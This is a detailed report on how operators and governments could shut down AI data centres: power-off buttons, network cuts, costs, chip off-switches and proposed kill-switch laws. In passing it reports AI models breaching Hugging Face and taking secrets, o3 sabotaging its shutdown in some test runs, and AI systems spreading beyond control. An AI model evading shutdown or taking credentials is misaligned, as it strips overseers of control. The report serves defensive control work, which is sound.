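Staff need much stronger evidence that a server's BMC is sound before using it to reinstall the server. The BMC supplies the new image and could alter it, and a meter cannot detect the change. If an intruder has had administrator access to the server, staff should first verify the BMC's firmware with something outside the BMC, such as a root of trust or a device that reads the memory chip directly, and then erase the BMC's settings and accounts. If they cannot do this, replacing the main board is safest. That is practical for a few servers but could take months for a whole cluster, so an operator should buy servers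 whose BMC firmware it can check from outside.

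## Can people on site cut the power or the network?

People on site can cut a cluster's power by opening the circuit breakers and its network by unplugging the cables. Neither requires a login, so they can do both even if nobody can sign in to the cluster or an intruder may control its management controllers. A remote intruder cannot plug a cable back in. However, someone who knows the building has to be there, and that person can stop only the machines inside it.

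### What does an emergency power-off button do?

Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button, usually red, beside each exit. NFPA, the association that publishes the US National Electrical Code, defines this kind of control as a device that works the disconnecting switch through a relay. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) describes a common arrangement in which pressing the button opens a large electrical switch or trips one or more circuit breakers. This cuts power to the computing equipment in the room but can leave the lights on.

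Cutting power this way takes seconds, compared with about four minutes for a scripted shutdown of NVIDIA's largest layout through its BMCs. A tripped breaker usually stays open until someone resets it by hand. Some large breakers have motors that let staff close them remotely, so in a takeover someone should padlock those in the open position.

The emergency power-off button exists for firefighters, who need to use hoses without touching live equipment. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which covers IT equipment rooms, requires a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or in a marked zone. It also requires a similar way to switch off the room's own cooling and close its smoke dampers.

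However, many data centres can avoid the disconnect requirement. Article 645 lets designers use cheaper and more flexible wiring, mostly under raised floors, if they also install the disconnect. Designers who follow the ordinary wiring rules do not have to apply the article. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* therefore says that power-off stations are not mandatory for data centres. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 admits having enforced the rule for years without checking whether it applied, and explains that the 2026 draft moved the conditions to another section but kept the article optional.

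The article also has an exception for systems that must run continuously for reasons such as public safety or business continuity, which an AI company could probably claim. According to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, a room with such systems needs no remote button if it has suitable cables, smoke detection and fire suppression, an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified people always available to show emergency crews how to do it. That procedure and those people are also most of what an operator needs for an override. A data centre that avoided Article 645 may have neither the button nor the procedure, so an AI company should ask whether its building follows the article and, if so, whether it uses the exception.

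### Why is cutting the grid supply not enough?

Data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, takes over at once and typically lasts several minutes. Generators start during that time and can run until they run out of fuel. If someone opens only the main switch from the grid, the computers will therefore keep running.

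*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An IT room's emergency disconnect must also separate the UPS batteries from the equipment they feed, according to Lamendola's *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips*.

Staff can stop a cluster by opening the breakers between the UPS and the racks. Some racks contain their own batteries, which staff must also disconnect. Alternatively, they can shut down every power source. On 1 March 2026, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates during Iranian attacks on the country and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon as saying that the fire department shut off power to both the facility and its generators.

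If outside authorities cut the power to a data centre, the operator may no longer control how long the outage lasts. After they cut the supply to an Amazon data centre in the UAE that had been struck by "objects", Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by ‘objects’* (2026) reports that two clusters lost power.

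### Unplugging the network instead

Disconnecting the building's outside links stops an intruder from sending commands or copying data out, but leaves the servers running. Investigators can then copy what is in the servers' memory, such as running programs, encryption keys and open connections, which a power cut would erase.

A large cluster has thousands of internal cables, but usually only a limited number of links leave the building, so staff have far fewer cables to find if they cut only the external links. They need a current list of these links, including the out-of-band network and any mobile-phone modems that equipment suppliers installed for maintenance, because one forgotten link can leave the cluster connected. Unplugging a cable is more reliable than blocking traffic in a switch's settings, since an intruder with administrator rights may be able to remove the block.

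Cutting a cluster's outside network links does not stop software already running inside it. In July 2026, cutting the outside links of OpenAI's research clusters could have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, but the models might still have used their administrator rights within the cluster. Some malicious programs also delete data when they lose contact with their controllers. If staff see files disappearing, they should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence.

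Cutting the outside network connection also locks out remote engineers and makes any outside identity provider unreachable, so staff need a console inside the building and an emergency credential that works without that provider.

If staff do not know whether the intruder is a person outside or a program inside, disconnecting the network first is usually better. It takes effect quickly, and staff can still cut the power a few minutes later.

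### How often do people cut the power by mistake?

Accidental power-offs certainly happen, but nobody seems to publish a good count. The most quoted figure comes from a 2013 survey of 584 US data-centre professionals by the Ponemon Institute, a research company. According to Mission Critical's *Survey Unplanned Outages Still a Challenge for Data Center Professionals*, 48% cited "accidental EPO/human error" (EPO is emergency power-off) as a root cause of unplanned outages. That category covers all human error, and respondents could name several causes, so the figure doesn't show how many outages were caused by accidental use of the power-off button.

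More recent figures do not show how many outages the button caused either. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power problems caused 45% of the most recent damaging outages among 96 respondents to a survey by the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. The most common power problems were failures of batteries, transfer switches and generators. In another Uptime survey, 92% of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. Fire-suppression systems, which can cut power when they release gas, caused a growing share of outages, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that accidental activation partly explains this.

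Backblaze's *Don’t Push That Button* describes an accidental power cut at a data centre that stored the backup company's data. When a security guard came in one evening, the door slammed, which knocked open the protective cover on the power-off button and set off an alarm. The guard pressed the button, hoping to silence the alarm, and shut off all power to that zone. The duty engineer had a plan within a minute or so, and power was back 28 minutes after the guard came in.

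The cover failed because its own alarm prompted the mistake. A clear label on the button saying it cuts the power, and a few minutes of training for guards as well as engineers, would probably have helped more than a stronger cover.

In other buildings, the power-off button has no cover. The New York subway's control centre lost power on 29 August 2021. Someone had most likely pressed an uncovered power-off button by hand, according to official findings reproduced in NANOG's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) reports that people also mistake the buttons for door releases, and that the code has allowed operators to put the control outside the room since 2011. Moving it away from the door handle removes much of that risk, but firefighters still need to be able to find it.

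A written rule also helps. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* tells people in a university server room to report a danger to the technical staff, and to press the power-off button themselves if no staff are available. An AI company could write a similar rule for a takeover that states who may order a power-off and what a guard should do if none of them answers.

### What does a sudden stop cost?

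Suppose a training run uses 10,000 accelerators and saves its state every 30 minutes. A stop is equally likely at any point between saves, so it destroys an average of 15 minutes of work, or 2,500 accelerator-hours. If the stop interrupts a save and corrupts the file, the run has to restart from the previous save and loses at least 30 minutes of work, or 5,000 accelerator-hours.

The restart usually costs more. Staff have to restore power in stages, check the machines, reload the saved state and confirm that training is running normally. If this takes two hours, another 20,000 accelerator-hours go unused. The table uses a price of $3 per accelerator-hour.

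| Loss | Accelerator-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last save | 2,500 | $7,500 |
| Two hours to restart | 20,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | 22,500 | $67,500 |
| Total if the restart takes a full day | 242,500 | $727,500 |

Recovery may take longer than two hours. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* describes a brief power interruption in February 2026 that restarted many of the cloud company's servers at once. The core systems began to recover automatically, but problems in computing and storage delayed full recovery.

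Damaged hardware could cost even more. If an abrupt stop ruined only ten accelerators at $40,000 each, replacing them would cost $400,000, about six times the total for a two-hour restart. Damage is more likely if cooling stops while the chips are still running, so a power-off control should shut down the computers before the cooling, or both at once.

Saving a training run's progress more often is a poor way to prepare for emergencies. If each save pauses the run for ten seconds, saving every 10 minutes instead of every 30 uses about 2,700 extra accelerator-hours a day, but it prevents the loss of only about 1,700 each time the run stops abruptly. More frequent saves may still be worthwhile if hardware faults interrupt the run several times a day. Donnellan and colleagues note that AI training sites repeatedly stop and restart runs because components fail, so their staff should already have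 plenty of practice at recovery.

These costs are small compared with the loss from a serious theft. If a stop costs $67,500 and would prevent the theft of a model worth $100 million, it is worthwhile when the chance that a theft is under way exceeds 0.07%, or about one in 1,500. Stopping a run for every alert would soon become expensive, but an operator could afford a few false alarms a year.

Stopping a service with live users loses little saved work, but it harms those users immediately. If the same 10,000 accelerators answered 5 million requests an hour, a two-hour stop would leave 10 million unanswered unless another site could take them. In Uptime's 2025 survey, 57% of respondents said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, and a fifth put the cost above $1 million. Those figures cover data centres of all kinds and exclude harm to people who rely on a service for something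 urgent. An operator should therefore decide in advance which services need a substitute before anyone cuts the power.

A backup site also makes cutting the power less effective. After a data centre in Oregon lost power on 2 November 2023, Cloudflare restored most of its control plane at another site in about six hours, although the whole incident lasted almost 41 hours (Prince, 2023, *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*). The same facility lost power again less than five months later (Cloudflare, *Major data center power failure (again)*). Moving to another site is valuable in such outages, but if staff cut the power to stop a misbehaving model, automatic recovery could restart it elsewhere minutes later.

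### Who can reach the machines?

At night, a data centre may have only guards and one technician. Prince writes that the overnight shift at the Oregon site was security staff and a technician who had been in the job for a week. The electronic door system was also down because the backup batteries did not power it. The technician had to restore power, but a new employee could find it just as hard to work out which breakers to open to cut it.

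Cutting power rack by rack takes longer in a large cluster. If one person needed half a minute to find and open each rack's breaker, 128 racks would take more than an hour. A switch for a whole room is much faster, so staff should know where it is and carry a paper plan of what it feeds. Specialists who have to travel may also face delays on arrival, as Facebook's engineers did at their own buildings in 2021.

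Customers of a cloud provider usually cannot enter the building. They have to phone the provider, which must confirm that the caller is genuine, since an impostor could call to cause an outage. The provider may also refuse to shut down a room that contains other customers' machines. The contract should therefore name the people who can order a disconnection, give them a number that someone answers at all hours, and set a maximum time for the provider to act. The provider also needs an up-to-date list of the customer's racks.

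One training job may span several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Cutting the power at one site might halt the job, or the other sites might continue it more slowly. Copies of a finished model are harder to stop because each can run without the others. In July, OpenAI overlooked one related version for several days. With off-switches built into chips, people would not have to travel to each building, but they would still need to know where the copies are.

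### Can a power cut stop AI that has spread?

Recent papers broadly agree that the answer depends on where the AI system is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely to personal computers, they are unsure whether shutdown is feasible. For that case, they suggest studying measures such as switching off parts of the electricity grid, which would also cut power to homes and hospitals.

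*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) mainly distinguishes incidents confined to one data centre, which developers might handle without outside help, from those that spread further. Gruetzemacher thinks few incidents would involve only two or three data centres, because a system that had left one would probably be running in many places. That is a plausible guess, although in July OpenAI's models breached another company while still running on OpenAI's own machines.

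Gruetzemacher also argues that automatic cut-offs should disconnect if they fail, and that operators should remove the threat before they restore power or connections. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without removing the threat. If its Control Room fails, models now stop by default, which suits research jobs. For a service people depend on, each fault in such a cut-off would cause an outage, so the operator would need a very reliable cut-off or a safe substitute for the service.

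A power cut may also stop one component without stopping the process it belongs to, a distinction Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* It may come too late, because other programs or people may already have acted on a model's output, and cutting the power does not undo what they did. An organisation may also keep the legal right to switch a system off but be unable to do so in practice, because it has no other way to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent alternatives and tested plans for switching to them.

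Colgan and colleagues conclude that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials would have to find the hardware, overcome its backup power and settle who had the authority to act. If the company refused to help, they would realistically have to go to court. This conclusion is consistent with that of Barnett and colleagues, who were judging the technical task, but it means that a fast shutdown depends heavily on the company that runs the building.

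All these papers rely on reasoning and comparisons with other emergencies, because nobody has publicly tested a shutdown against an AI system that had spread and was resisting.

### When the emergency system is the target

In 2017, intruders put malware, later named Triton, into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system shuts down equipment when, for example, pressure rises too high, and it runs on separate computers from those that run the plant. An intruder who controlled it might have stopped it from acting in an emergency, or shut down the plant at will.

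The intruders apparently revealed their presence by accident. In June and again in August, the safety controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. The shutdowns injured nobody. Staff seem to have mistaken the first for an ordinary equipment failure, and investigators found the malware only after the second, which gave the intruders about two more months. In 2022, US prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

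The controllers stopped the equipment when they detected a fault, rather than leaving it to run unprotected. But intruders had reached them from the plant's other networks, and staff had left a physical switch on the controllers in a position that allowed program changes. The remedies were to isolate the safety network, keep the switch locked except during approved work, and raise an alarm whenever someone moved it.

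An AI cluster could have a similar weakness. NVIDIA's design connects the cluster to the building management system, and some sites may put their power controls on the same network. An intruder on that network might be able to disable the emergency power-off or use it to cut power to the cluster. A button wired directly to the breakers, with no network connection, avoids both problems. Staff should treat an unexplained power-off as a possible attack until they know the cause. They should also test the button one zone at a time during planned maintenance, because they can't tell by looking at it whether it has been disabled.

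## Should AI infrastructure have a permanent override?

The owner of a data centre can already cut its power, and can usually switch off its servers through their management controllers. A permanent override would go further, because the owner could not remove it and someone else might hold it. Some proposals would build such an override into the chips, and others would create it by law.

An access override, such as a break-glass account, lets its holder sign in, read data and change the system, while a stop-only override, such as a power-off button, only lets its holder halt the machines. Public arguments about "backdoors" and "kill switches" often confuse the two, even though only an access override would let a thief copy a model's weights.

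### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about the H20, an AI chip sold in China. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, denied this in an August blog post.

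NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches. NVIDIA's GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI clusters, so anyone who learned to trigger a universal switch could disable all of them. The company calls such a switch a single point of failure. It prefers several layers of safeguards, so that no one flaw can shut a system down.

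That argument is strong against a secret switch that uses the same command on every chip, but weaker against a control that the maker discloses, builds only into data-centre chips, and protects with a different key for each batch. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to reject the idea, since Chinese customers would be reluctant to buy chips that an American company could turn off.

NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip as a historical example. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, and would hold the keys to each one so that it could listen to calls when it had legal authority. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, and few people adopted the chip. Clipper is good evidence that designers can miss flaws in a built-in control and that customers may avoid it. But Clipper's override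 gave access to the content of calls, which a control that only switched the telephone off would not have done.

The dispute is largely about who can shut the hardware down remotely. The company mainly objects to remote controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but it accepts optional software that the user controls. By that standard, the BMCs in its own racks are acceptable, even though a script could use them to switch off thousands of servers in minutes.

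### Machines that their operator cannot log in to

Amazon and Apple have removed even their own staff's access to some servers. According to Amazon's *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System*, nobody can log in to the Nitro servers that run its customers' virtual machines, or read those machines' memory. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, which the system checks and logs, and no command gives them customer data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

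Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Its servers have no remote login and release only the kinds of logs and measurements that Apple specified in advance. Apple deliberately made no exception for staff dealing with an outage. It also publishes a record of the software its servers may run, and a phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software on that record.

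Operators can still stop and replace these machines. Amazon can halt a virtual machine, take a faulty server out of service or update its software. Apple can stop sending requests to a server, restart it or install a new published version. Engineers replace a broken server instead of signing in to repair it.

Replacing servers instead of logging in to them suits a service that answers short requests, because another server can take the next one. It is less suitable for a training job that runs for weeks across thousands of chips, where a rare fault may require someone to examine the machines while they are running. Without logins, nobody can investigate a fault that the logs do not cover. Rogers' engineers lost many hours when they could not read their routers' logs, so an operator that removes logins has to choose carefully what to log.

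Removing logins also makes the system that restarts and reinstalls the servers more important. An intruder who controls that system can stop the service, and an operator locked out of it may have no other remote way to manage the servers. That system therefore needs its own emergency access, as does the key that signs new software. Even so, these designs greatly reduce what an intruder could read, and they show that a large operator can retain the ability to stop its machines without being able to look inside them.

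### How would an off-switch inside a chip work?

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building an override into the AI chip that can only stop it. The override is meant mainly for stolen or smuggled chips whose location is unknown, because a shutdown signal could not reliably reach them. The chip therefore works only while it keeps receiving permission, an arrangement known as a dead man's switch.

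The maker would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing.

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its part.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that number.
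4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the maker has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

The random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. Having many blocks partly addresses NVIDIA's objection, because someone trying to run the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

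However, thousands of blocks that trust the same key do not protect against the theft or loss of that key. Petrie recommends storing the keys in hardware security modules, requiring a quorum to use them, backing them up in several places, and giving different batches of chips different keys. These measures would help, but the authoriser could still cause every chip in a batch to fail.

The paper describes other drawbacks. New chips take years to design and make, and longer to displace the old ones. Leading chip designers would have to do substantial work, which seems unlikely without a law, given NVIDIA's position. The blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and flaws in them could lock out legitimate users. Outsiders could trust the lock only after a detailed investigation of how the maker designed and manufactured the chip and installed the keys. The paper also leaves open how the authoriser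 should decide who gets a licence.

The random numbers could also carry secrets out of a data centre that has no outside connection. Petrie estimates that sending them requires about 10 kilobytes. If that is the figure for one chip, a cluster of 9,216 GPUs that requested authorization daily would send about 92 megabytes a day. Copying a terabyte of model weights at that rate would take about 30 years, but a stolen signing key would fit easily into one day's messages.

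Petrie earlier proposed a firmware version, which could be ready sooner because it would use security hardware that chips already have. However, someone able to tamper with the chip could defeat it more easily.

### How long should permission last?

A chip cannot distinguish a refusal by the authoriser from a network failure. Suppose a full allowance lasts two days of constant use and the authoriser refills it every day. If the authoriser then refuses permission or the network fails, a chip in constant use will run for another one to two days.

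| Full allowance lasts | Authoriser refills it every | Outage the chip can always survive | Time until a refusal stops the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 to 2 hours |
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 1 to 2 days |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 6 to 7 days |

Rogers' 2022 outage lasted about 26 hours. Under the two-day arrangement, an outage that long would stop roughly one chip in twelve if the refills were spread evenly over the day, which would be enough to halt a training job that needs all its chips. Under the seven-day arrangement the job would keep running, but an unauthorised job would also keep running for most of a week.

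A power cut would also reset every allowance to zero. Staff who had cut the power and unplugged the network to stop an intruder could not resume work until they obtained a new licence for every block on every chip. As a fallback, the paper suggests sending the messages by satellite or carrying them on storage devices. Staff would have to rehearse this like any other emergency route.

An embedded off-switch is therefore a poor tool for an emergency measured in minutes, since circuit breakers and OpenAI's Control Room are much faster. The off-switch could be more useful for disabling stolen chips over a period of weeks, which the owner's circuit breakers cannot do.

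### Which objections apply to which override?

If an override is stolen or malfunctions, the consequences depend on whether it grants access, stops machines on command, or stops them when permission runs out.

| Event | Access override | Stop on command | Stop without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes the key | The thief can read or change whatever the key opens | The thief can stop the machines | The thief can keep unauthorised chips running |
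| The holder loses every copy of the key | Nobody can get in by this route | Nobody can stop the machines by this route | All the machines eventually stop |
| The network fails | A remote holder cannot get in | A remote holder cannot stop the machines | The machines stop when their allowance runs out |

Loss of privacy and theft of model weights are serious objections to an access override, but they barely apply to the other two kinds of override. Sabotage and extortion are risks with all three. Someone who could stop a company's whole service could demand money to leave it alone. The intruder at Code Spaces also demanded money, but had the additional power to delete the company's data.

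The harm from a false stop depends on what the machines do. Stopping a training run by mistake might cost tens of thousands of dollars, while stopping a chip in an air-traffic system could endanger lives. A permanent stop-only override is therefore easiest to justify in clusters that train models, and should be hardest to trigger remotely in systems whose users have no substitute.

A permanent access override is harder to defend than an emergency credential. Staff need a way to repair a cluster after a lockout, but they can keep an emergency credential locked away and replace it after use. If the same power were built permanently into every chip, nobody could revoke it without replacing the hardware.

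### Who should hold it?

The company that runs the models knows most about what is running and can act fastest. It also bears the losses from stopping them, which may affect its judgement. OpenAI's staff, for example, restarted their hacking tests too soon in July 2026. In a takeover, the intruder may have stolen the company's own credentials.

A cloud provider can stop a customer's machines without the customer's credentials, so its override can still work after someone takes over the customer's accounts. On servers like Amazon's, it can do this without reading the customer's data. But a provider may not know which of the customer's jobs is dangerous, and can't stop copies of it running elsewhere.

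A permanent override could let a government act against a company that refused to stop. According to Colgan and colleagues, US officials could not currently do this quickly and lawfully. But officials would usually depend on the company to find the right machines. A remote government switch would also be an obvious target for other states, and foreign customers might fear its use in a trade dispute. China's complaint about the H20 suggests that even the suspicion of such a switch can harm sales.

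A government can avoid most of those dangers if it has the legal power to order a shutdown and the company or provider has the physical means to carry it out. This would fail if the company and provider both refused, or if an intruder had disabled every way they had to shut the cluster down, so inspectors would need to check that people on site could still cut the power.

Petrie suggests that several parties could share control of an embedded off-switch. A quorum usually prevents one party from acting alone, but if three governments must all sign a licence for the chips to run, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. The chips would also stop if one government were unreachable, much as one lost key part ruined the cryptographers' election in 2025. If any two signatures were enough, unreachable governments would stop the chips far less often, but one government could no longer stop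 them alone.

### What does current law require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let a person supervise the systems. That person must be able to disregard a system's output and safely halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, the act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

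The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Even then, the stop button will apply to the AI product, so a recruiter could halt a screening tool while the servers behind it kept running for everyone else.

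Since August 2025, another part of the act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Sensible protection might include emergency access, but the act does not specifically require a company to be able to get back in after a lockout.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights and respond to serious incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report such an incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties could reveal that a company is unprepared, but the law does not require an off-switch or set any standard for administrator accounts, servers or power.

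An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required more. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. A separate clause covered the servers themselves and would have required companies that operate computing clusters to be able to shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was.

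### The American kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' breach of Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would verify the shutdown, inspecting the site if necessary.

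Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) includes throttling, or slowing a model down, in its description of the required capability. But in the bill's text, slowing the model and limiting its computing power are only measures the department must consider when it writes the rules. The bill does not mention administrator credentials or the power supply. The department might interpret the duty to maintain a shutdown capability as requiring one that works during a lockout, but a company could argue that an ordinary software control is enough.

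*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the bill's targets as models that endanger human life or the economy. The bill's text also covers any model that, outside structured testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but officials would have considerable discretion over what counts as an incident.

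The bill might not have covered the July breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others. Officials could argue that the test exemption ended when the models left their controlled environment. The requirement that the company offer the system to others would be harder to get around and could also exclude a model still in training.

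The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. If a technical defect made the shutdown control fail, the company would not have violated the law as long as it corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That deadline may be reasonable for a fault found in a drill, but it is far too lenient for one that staff discover during a takeover.

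The bill was still in committee at the end of November, though Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, concerns transparency, audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations in those areas.

### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* sets out an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with cross-party support. The amendment would have allowed ministers to be given the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in it, when an AI-related security failure posed a catastrophic risk.

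Sobel's amendment is unusual in covering preparation. It would have required data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel for receiving it and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another, which might have delayed OpenAI's restart on 7 July. The High Court could have cancelled the government's measures or awarded compensation. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early June, and the bill later moved to the House of Lords.

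In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers in the UK, including the power to shut down data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea, and Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". That is partly true, because many models that British people use run abroad, but it is a weaker objection to shutting down a particular data centre in Britain.

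Ministers have since preferred narrower measures. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider how to report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to respond when an AI agent causes one. An amendment followed on 19 October to help understand such incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A government clause tabled that month would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever they are, Smith reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The published purpose of these powers is wider, but inspectors could use them to examine an operator's emergency access.

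*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that the bill was still awaiting a major vote in mid-November. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI, a principle for negotiation that imposes no technical duty.

| Measure | Status | What it reaches |
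|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with application postponed to 2027 and 2028 | The AI product |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Company plans and incident reports |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The AI product and rented servers |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | The AI product and user accounts, possibly computing power |
| Sobel and Clement-Jones amendments | Proposed, and opposed by the UK government | The AI product and whole data centres, including their power |
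| UK government's October measures | Proposed | Incident reporting and inspection |

None of these measures expressly requires a company to keep an emergency administrator account. Shutdown laws are mostly written for cases where the company still controls its cluster and only needs an order to stop. If the cluster has been taken over, the company may be unable to comply even if it wants to.

### What have AI companies promised?

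AI companies' best-known promises about shutdown are about how their models behave. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that places human control above a model's abilities, independence and success at its task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft says models must accept shutdown and must fail a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

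Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct or shut them down. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to evade shutdown or gather credentials without authorisation, but they took hundreds of secrets in July.

A model can also fail to follow an explicit instruction about shutdown. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be switched off, and the model sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. The test was artificial and the model is now old, so the rate can't be applied to current models. But the result is a good reason to put the shutdown mechanism where the model cannot change it.

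Training a model to accept shutdown is still worthwhile, because a cooperative model is less likely to interfere with the people stopping it. But the training cannot help them if their accounts no longer work, and it has no effect on a human intruder who wants the model to keep running.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves. The agreement committed them to making that decision but did not require equipment to carry it out, although some press reports called it a kill switch.

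Promises about the operator's own controls are rarer. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for the principle that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. OpenAI has made more concrete commitments through Control Room and its promise of break-glass access to its clusters. It has published how quickly Control Room should stop a model, but does not appear to have published how quickly its engineers could regain access during a lockout. A company could safely disclose that time and the date of the drill in which staff measured it.
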